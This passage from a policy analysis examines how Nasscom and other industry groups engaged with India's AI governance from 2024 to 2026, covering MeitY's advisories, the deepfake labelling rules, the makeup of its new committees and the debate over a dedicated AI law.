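The match looks close on all four issues. *India's AI guidelines favour coordination over control* (Lokmat Times, 2025) reports that Nasscom called the line on a separate law a "near-verbatim reflection of our position", but the newsletter has no such line. The newsletter doesn't mention liability either, so the match on that issue rests on what Nasscom said after seeing the result.

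The committee also went further than Nasscom. It expected regulators to turn some voluntary measures into binding minimum requirements as the industry matures, and suggested that MeitY might publish a compliance schedule within 9 to 12 months. It wanted complaint systems to be mandatory for companies, and it wanted human oversight in sensitive sectors. Nasscom praised the guidelines for not regulating "hypothetical harms", but the committee discussed loss of control over AI systems and possible covert coordination between them, and called for research to anticipate such risks.

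In addition to companies' mistakes, the committee wanted the incident database to include classified intelligence on AI-enabled disinformation and cyberattacks. Nasscom acknowledged having some differences over the scope of voluntary commitments, sandboxes and the routing of incident reports, according to The Mainstream's *Nasscom says India's AI guidelines focus on coordination, not control* (2025).

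### Why a match does not prove influence

Two of the four ideas, voluntary commitments and an incident database, were in the January 2025 report before Nasscom commented on it. Prasada had already set out the preference for voluntary measures in his December 2024 answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), Parliament's upper house. Nasscom's submission therefore can't have been the origin of any of this. Nasscom could have had influence earlier, through Ghosh's seat on the subcommittee, but there is no public record of what she said there.

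The committee had other sources for the same ideas. On incident reporting, it cited work by two of its own members, Ravindran and Agarwal. CeRAI's *AI Incident Reporting* also covers how to design a database and who should run it. On voluntary measures, the committee cited Mohanty's paper. On liability, it noted the RBI committee's advice to tolerate a firm's first or one-off AI failure.

In its *Submissions on the AI Governance Guidelines Development Report*, DSCI asked for voluntary incident reporting without fear of punishment. DSCI has ties to Nasscom, so this isn't independent support. But elsewhere DSCI asked for stricter oversight of high-risk AI, citing the EU's AI Act as an example.

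The same caution applies to Nasscom's critics. In February 2026 MeitY required labels on AI-generated content, which is close to the disclosure duty that IT for Change had recommended, but the similarity alone doesn't show that IT for Change wrote the rule.

The documents themselves offer better evidence of influence. The January 2025 subcommittee set out to align its recommendations with the work of the OECD, NITI Aayog and industry bodies such as Nasscom, according to Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025). The final guidelines cite Nasscom's playbook and its figures on AI adoption. So both groups had Nasscom's material and thought it worth using, but this does not show that Nasscom changed a recommendation.

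The documentary evidence is stronger for iSPIRT. The committee devoted several pages to "techno-legal" regulation, which means building legal requirements into software so that a system complies by design. In those pages it cited an essay by Matthan and an FAQ that iSPIRT published in September 2025, while the committee was at work. iSPIRT, Sharma's organisation, was promoting the idea while Sharma sat on the committee that recommended it.

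### TPEC and AIGEG

The drafting committee's members sat as individuals. Nasscom gained its own seat on 13 April 2026, when MeitY created two permanent bodies, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) and the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC), which advises AIGEG.

MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) gives three of TPEC's six seats to representatives of Nasscom, DSCI and MAIT. The ministry's secretary, its most senior civil servant, chairs the committee. Two academics, Ravindran and IIT Gandhinagar director Rajat Moona, hold the remaining seats.

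The drafting committee had proposed a small group of experts in fields such as frontier research, engineering, law, public administration and national security, and did not suggest seats for trade associations. MeitY gave trade associations half the seats. Nasscom and its offshoot DSCI together hold a third of all seats, while CII, iSPIRT and civil-society groups have none.

TPEC's job is to brief AIGEG on important questions of AI policy, new AI capabilities, risks and regulatory gaps, developments abroad and India's AI diplomacy. Its work on regulatory gaps probably matters most to industry, because the case for any new law would start there. TPEC cannot make rules. AIGEG and the ministries make the final decisions, according to Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026).

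Industry has no seat on the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) lists ten members. The IT minister is chair and the minister of state is vice-chair. The others are the Principal Scientific Adviser, the Chief Economic Adviser, the head of NITI Aayog, the top civil servants for telecommunications, economic affairs, science and MeitY, and a representative of the national security secretariat. AIGEG coordinates AI policy across ministries and studies whether laws need amending. MeitY also told it to work with industry and others on a ten-year plan for deploying AI, to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", and to assess the effect on jobs, though the labour ministry is not a member.

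Regulators are also missing from the committees. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* and the drafting committee had both urged the government to include them. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reported that their exclusion had raised questions about how comprehensive the new system was. The RBI, which supervises AI in banks, has no seat on either committee, while an industry association has a formal route to the government's main AI policy body.

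The associations' input goes through MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, who chairs TPEC and convenes AIGEG. They can't count on him to be sympathetic. By July 2026 he was saying that India might need a dedicated AI law (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

DSCI had held a similar seat before. In November 2024 a court hearing petitions about deepfakes ordered the government to name the members of a MeitY committee on the subject. CeRAI lists nine: three MeitY officials, the director of the national cybercrime centre, Ravindran, a legal representative, and one person each from DSCI (the only industry body), a government computing centre and Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, a private university. The court told the committee to consult victims of deepfakes, online platforms and telecoms companies. MeitY's order creating TPEC has no similar instruction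 to consult anyone.

### The case for industry seats, and the case against

According to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026), MeitY argues that AIGEG needs expert advice to make well-informed decisions, and that TPEC brings together people from academic research, the technology industry and digital policy. Tech Observer added that senior officials could draw on this knowledge without developing it themselves, which matters to a ministry as short of technical staff as MeitY. Nasscom made a similar point in June 2026 when, as IANS reported, it called for workable rules informed by experience of deploying technology in difficult conditions.

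In its comments on the January 2025 report, DSCI warned that deleting someone's data, or letting a person withdraw consent, may not be technically feasible once an advanced model has learned from the data. Officials need to know this to avoid writing rules that companies can't follow. But the warning is also an argument for lighter duties on the companies DSCI represents, and an official without technical training may struggle to separate the engineering from the lobbying.

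The civil-society groups that Mohanty interviewed for his 2025 paper called self-regulation self-serving because of this conflict of interest. The Internet Governance Project, a university-based research group, asked for checks and balances in how the government formed its new AI bodies. In *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'*, Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues (2025) asked for a diverse range of stakeholders on the coordinating committee. Both requests came more than a year before MeitY chose the members of AIGEG and TPEC.

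A seat for a consumer group or a trade union would add a member with a reason to challenge the associations' claims, though it would not remove the conflict. Challenging those claims now falls to two professors and the chair. MeitY's order doesn't require TPEC's members to declare their interests or the committee to publish its advice, so outsiders cannot compare what Nasscom recommends there with what the government later does.

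## How has industry responded when MeitY moved towards binding AI rules?

The India AI Governance Guidelines, which Nasscom praised, are not binding, but MeitY has been stricter elsewhere. In March 2024 it told platforms to get permission before offering unreliable AI models. Founders and investors attacked the requirement, and MeitY dropped it within two weeks. In February 2026 MeitY required labels on AI-generated content, and by mid-2026 it was discussing an AI law. By October 2026, though, Nasscom's chairman was asking for binding rules.

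### The permission requirement of March 2024

MeitY issued its first advisory on AI models on 1 March 2024, NDTV reported. A journalist had recently asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist. Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) linked the advisory to that answer and to the government's growing scrutiny of foreign technology companies before the general election, which was weeks away.

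The advisory told intermediaries and platforms to:

- get the government's "explicit permission" before making an under-tested or unreliable AI model available to users in India;
- label such a model's output as possibly wrong, if need be with a pop-up asking users to consent;
- prevent bias, discrimination and threats to the electoral process;
- label synthetic media and text, or embed metadata, so that people could identify it;
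- report to MeitY by 16 March on what they had done.

MeitY did not explain how to apply for permission, how long a decision would take, or how unreliable a model had to be to need it. Read literally, the clause covered every large language model, because they all make mistakes.

The advisory's legal force was doubtful because advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* pointed out. MeitY presented this one as part of the due diligence that platforms owe under the IT Rules, which implied that a platform ignoring it might lose safe harbour. But the IT Rules did not require anyone to seek permission for software. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called it a "rushed foray into AI regulation". Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then minister of state for electronics and IT, described the advisory as a signal of future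 regulation and asked companies to comply in the meantime, so start-ups could hardly treat it as optional.

The loudest critics of the advisory were individuals. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Martin Casado, a partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called it a travesty. Pratik Desai, whose company Kisan AI builds tools for farmers, said it was demotivating after four years of work on AI for Indian agriculture. Start-ups argued the approval requirement could hold back AI innovation in India, according to Mondaq's *AI in the Spotlight*.

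Chandrasekhar replied on 4 March that only large platforms would need permission and that start-ups were exempt. He argued that Indian users should not be test subjects for unreliable models, and that a company could not excuse unlawful output by saying its model was still unreliable. He described permission, labels and user consent as insurance for platforms against lawsuits from users.

His exemption did not change the advisory, which still applied to "all intermediaries or platforms". But the list of recipients supports his account. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) reported that the ministry had sent the advisory to eight large services, of which only ShareChat is Indian: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google and YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and LinkedIn, and ShareChat. The founders had good reason to worry about the wording, but MeitY seems to have had mainly big platforms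 in mind from the start.

### What the replacement kept

MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. According to Lexplosion, which tracks legal compliance for companies, the new version dropped the permission requirement and the report due on 16 March. Platforms still had to warn users about unreliable models, guard against bias and threats to elections, and make synthetic content identifiable.

Lawyers and researchers gave different reasons for MeitY's retreat. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) said it was "presumably" due to industry concerns. Mondaq described it more definitely as a response to the backlash, especially from start-ups. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* pointed to ambiguities in the first text. Nachiappan (2024), in *India’s Nimble AI Approach*, saw the withdrawal as a sign of the government's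 agility.

These explanations are compatible, since much of the backlash concerned the ambiguities. The timing also makes public criticism a likely cause, since the exemption came after three days and the replacement after two weeks. But this is no reason to credit Nasscom, because the best-known critics were speaking for themselves, and neither AZB & Partners nor Mondaq singled out the association when referring to industry concerns.

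Approval before launch became an issue again in 2026, over a feature unrelated to AI. After WhatsApp announced optional usernames on 29 June, MeitY gave it three days to explain why the feature should not lead to action under section 79 of the IT Act, IAPP reported. MeitY feared that criminals would misuse usernames, and asked WhatsApp to delay the Indian launch until consultations were complete. By August, according to IAPP, the episode had raised questions about whether safe harbour was becoming a way to approve products before launch. A large platform releasing a new AI feature could face a similar request, even without a general rule requiring permission.

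### Labels become compulsory

MeitY returned to labelling on 22 October 2025 with a draft amendment to the IT Rules, this time using a power that could bind companies. The final version took effect on 20 February 2026. The table compares the two texts.

| Issue | Draft, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 | Change for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of label | At least 10% of the visible area, or the first 10% of an audio clip | Prominent and easy to notice, with no fixed size; audio needs a disclosure at the start | Easier |
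| Content covered | Any computer-generated or altered information that reasonably appears authentic, which could include text | Audio, images and video that look or sound real and could pass for a real person or event | Narrower |
| Ordinary editing | No clear exemption | Exempt if done in good faith, for example colour correction, compression or noise reduction | Easier |
| Metadata | Permanent metadata or a unique identifier | Still required, but only as far as technically feasible | Somewhat easier |
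| Uploads to large platforms | Users declare AI-generated content; the platform checks and labels it | Kept | Little change |
| Removal after a court order or government notice | Existing limit of 36 hours left alone | 3 hours | Much harder |
| Removal of intimate images after a complaint | Existing limit of 24 hours left alone | 2 hours | Much harder |

Under the draft, a clothing shop that used AI to brighten a photograph of a real model might have needed a label across a tenth of the picture, though nobody would be deceived. The final rules exempt that kind of editing. They still require a label on a realistic AI-made video of a person who does not exist, but its maker can choose the label's size to suit the screen.

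These changes let companies that sell editing software offer routine corrections without labelling every result, and a company whose chatbot writes only text falls outside the labelling duty. Advertisers and film-makers no longer have to give up a tenth of the picture to a label. The large platforms gain less, because they must still ask users about their uploads and check the answers.

The industry also lost badly on takedown times. The three-hour limit covers all unlawful content, not just deepfakes. Within three hours of a notice, a platform must find the post, decide whether the notice is valid and, if so, remove the post. Google can keep lawyers and moderators on duty all night, but a small Indian forum probably can't. Both have an incentive to remove first and check later, since a mistaken removal usually harms a platform less than losing safe harbour.

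The October draft did not include the shorter limits, so companies commenting on it had no three-hour limit to oppose. The consultation also could not have tested whether platforms of different sizes could meet that limit.

Comparing the drafts does not show who won the concessions. Platforms, software companies and advertisers all had reasons to dislike the 10 per cent label, and MeitY may have reconsidered it independently. Some lawyers who advise business welcomed the result, or at least its purpose. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for companies and their lawyers, described the amendments as "much-needed".

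MeitY published the India AI Governance Guidelines two weeks after the labelling draft, and Nasscom praised the decision to use existing laws instead of passing a new one. That decision spared companies a general AI law, but it left platforms exposed to binding rules that MeitY could write quickly under the existing IT Act, as it did with labels and three-hour takedowns.

### The turn towards an AI law

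At the end of 2025 the government still opposed a general AI law. S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said that under "no circumstances do we want to get in the way of innovation", according to Outlook Money's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI*. He thought intellectual property and data protection law already covered many of the issues, but warned that the government would act if AI caused harm. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that the government told the Rajya Sabha on 19 December that a single law across all sectors was not needed at that stage.

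Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, changed course on 11 June 2026, telling the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new AI law because the technology had changed so much since the IT Act of 2000, IAPP reported. He also said discussions with industry were under way and that the government would try to balance innovation and regulation, according to DT Next's *Roll out of separate AI law in offing, says Krishnan*.

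In July Krishnan said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He would not say when a law might appear, because officials can prepare a draft but do not control what happens to it next. IAPP reported that he also said that month that MeitY would begin talks with different groups and start drafting. Industry was therefore in the discussion before MeitY had published a draft.

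On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) reported that it would be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, a term iSPIRT had promoted for building legal requirements into software. Vaishnaw wanted the paper to concentrate on safety, and mentioned deepfakes and workers' skills. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he also said industry would have to take primary responsibility for tackling AI's risks. That could mean legal duties for companies or more self-regulation with some legal backing.

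Vaishnaw took a firmer line on 23 October, telling a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now justified a law and that people should oversee AI systems and their use. But he gave no draft obligations and moved the paper's release to the "coming weeks", EconoTimes reported. He did not explain why the government had changed its mind since December.

The consultation paper had still not appeared on 6 December. *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that MeitY attributed the delay to those developments, and notes global concern about AI and encryption. A ministry might reasonably pause if new models had changed the risks it was writing about. MeitY's explanation is not evidence that companies had lobbied for more time.

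Some companies may face new obligations sooner through other regulators. In June the RBI told banks to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their handling of cyber risks from frontier AI, IAPP reported. Later that month the RBI published draft guidance on the risks of models that banks use, including AI models from outside suppliers. An Indian services company that builds a credit-scoring model could therefore face stricter demands from its bank client before MeitY finishes an AI law.

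### Nasscom's chairman asks for binding rules

Industry's tone changed most sharply after 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump and executives from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact, in Washington. The companies promised internal monitoring, oversight teams, outside audits and supervision by their boards. The Press Trust of India asked Indian executives and analysts whether India should do something similar, and Business Standard carried the report as *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026).

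Srikanth Velamakanni, chairman of Nasscom and chief executive of the analytics company Fractal, said India should not simply copy the accord. He called voluntary approaches "necessary but woefully insufficient" and asked for binding rules on matters including transparency and AI incidents. He said safety must stay ahead of capability to prevent catastrophic risks as AI systems gain more autonomy and access to other systems. He also wanted India to work with other countries to address those risks while ensuring that citizens of India and other developing countries keep access to the most advanced models.

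This differed sharply from Nasscom's statement of November 2025, which had praised the national guidelines for not regulating "hypothetical harms". Velamakanni wanted action on catastrophes before they happened.

Velamakanni also cited medicines and aviation as industries where competent regulators had improved safety and public trust without stopping innovation. Companies in both industries need official approval before selling important products. He was not quoted as asking for a similar system for AI, but his examples fit poorly with the industry's anger in March 2024 over a much vaguer approval requirement.

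Velamakanni's remarks do not by themselves commit Nasscom or its members. IANS reported that in June 2026 the association had asked for governance "rooted in practical implementation", a phrase that fits either voluntary codes or law. The two positions may also be closer than they appear, because Nasscom had accepted amendments to existing statutes where there were real gaps, so MeitY could make some of the rules Velamakanni wants without a general AI act.

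### Other executives

Others in the same report made narrower requests. Ganesh Gopalan, co-founder of the Indian company Gnani.ai, wanted the same rules for global and Indian models because their makers compete for the same customers. Amit Khanna, a partner at the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat, thought an industry commitment should ensure that AI works reliably in Indian languages and does not exploit people who know little about it. Soumen Mandal, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, wanted any commitment to include testing before release, independent audits, reports of serious problems and named people responsible for risks. Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) described a split between self-regulation and binding mandates, and said many of the experts preferred a mixture.

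The view of Sunil Mittal, chairman of the telecoms company Bharti Airtel, was closer to Velamakanni's. He told the Bloomberg New Economy Forum that it would be "foolish" to wait for an accident before introducing safeguards, according to Rediff's *Bharti Airtel Chairman Calls For Urgent AI Regulation Before Accidents Occur* (2026). He too compared AI with aviation, but he wanted a global framework, which might take much longer than an Indian law and could leave MeitY with little to do in the meantime.

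Sandip Patel, who runs IBM in India and South Asia, favoured India's existing approach. On 13 October he called it "very smart" because it regulated AI without stifling innovation and investment, IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026) reported. He also called AI governance critical. The approach was already under review by then, as Vaishnaw had promised the consultation paper five days earlier.

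Much of this disagreement may be about which companies a law would cover. Strict duties for makers of frontier models would apply mainly to foreign developers, while many Indian companies build applications on those models. These Indian companies could welcome audits and incident reports from their suppliers and still object to the same duties for themselves. Gopalan's demand for equal rules would be harder to satisfy, because a reporting system that OpenAI can easily afford might be a serious expense for Gnani.ai.

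The executives also spoke almost entirely about companies. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) argued that an Indian AI act should sort uses by risk, as the EU's does, and hold the state to the same standard as business. Such an act would cover government departments that buy and use AI, many of which are customers of Nasscom's members.
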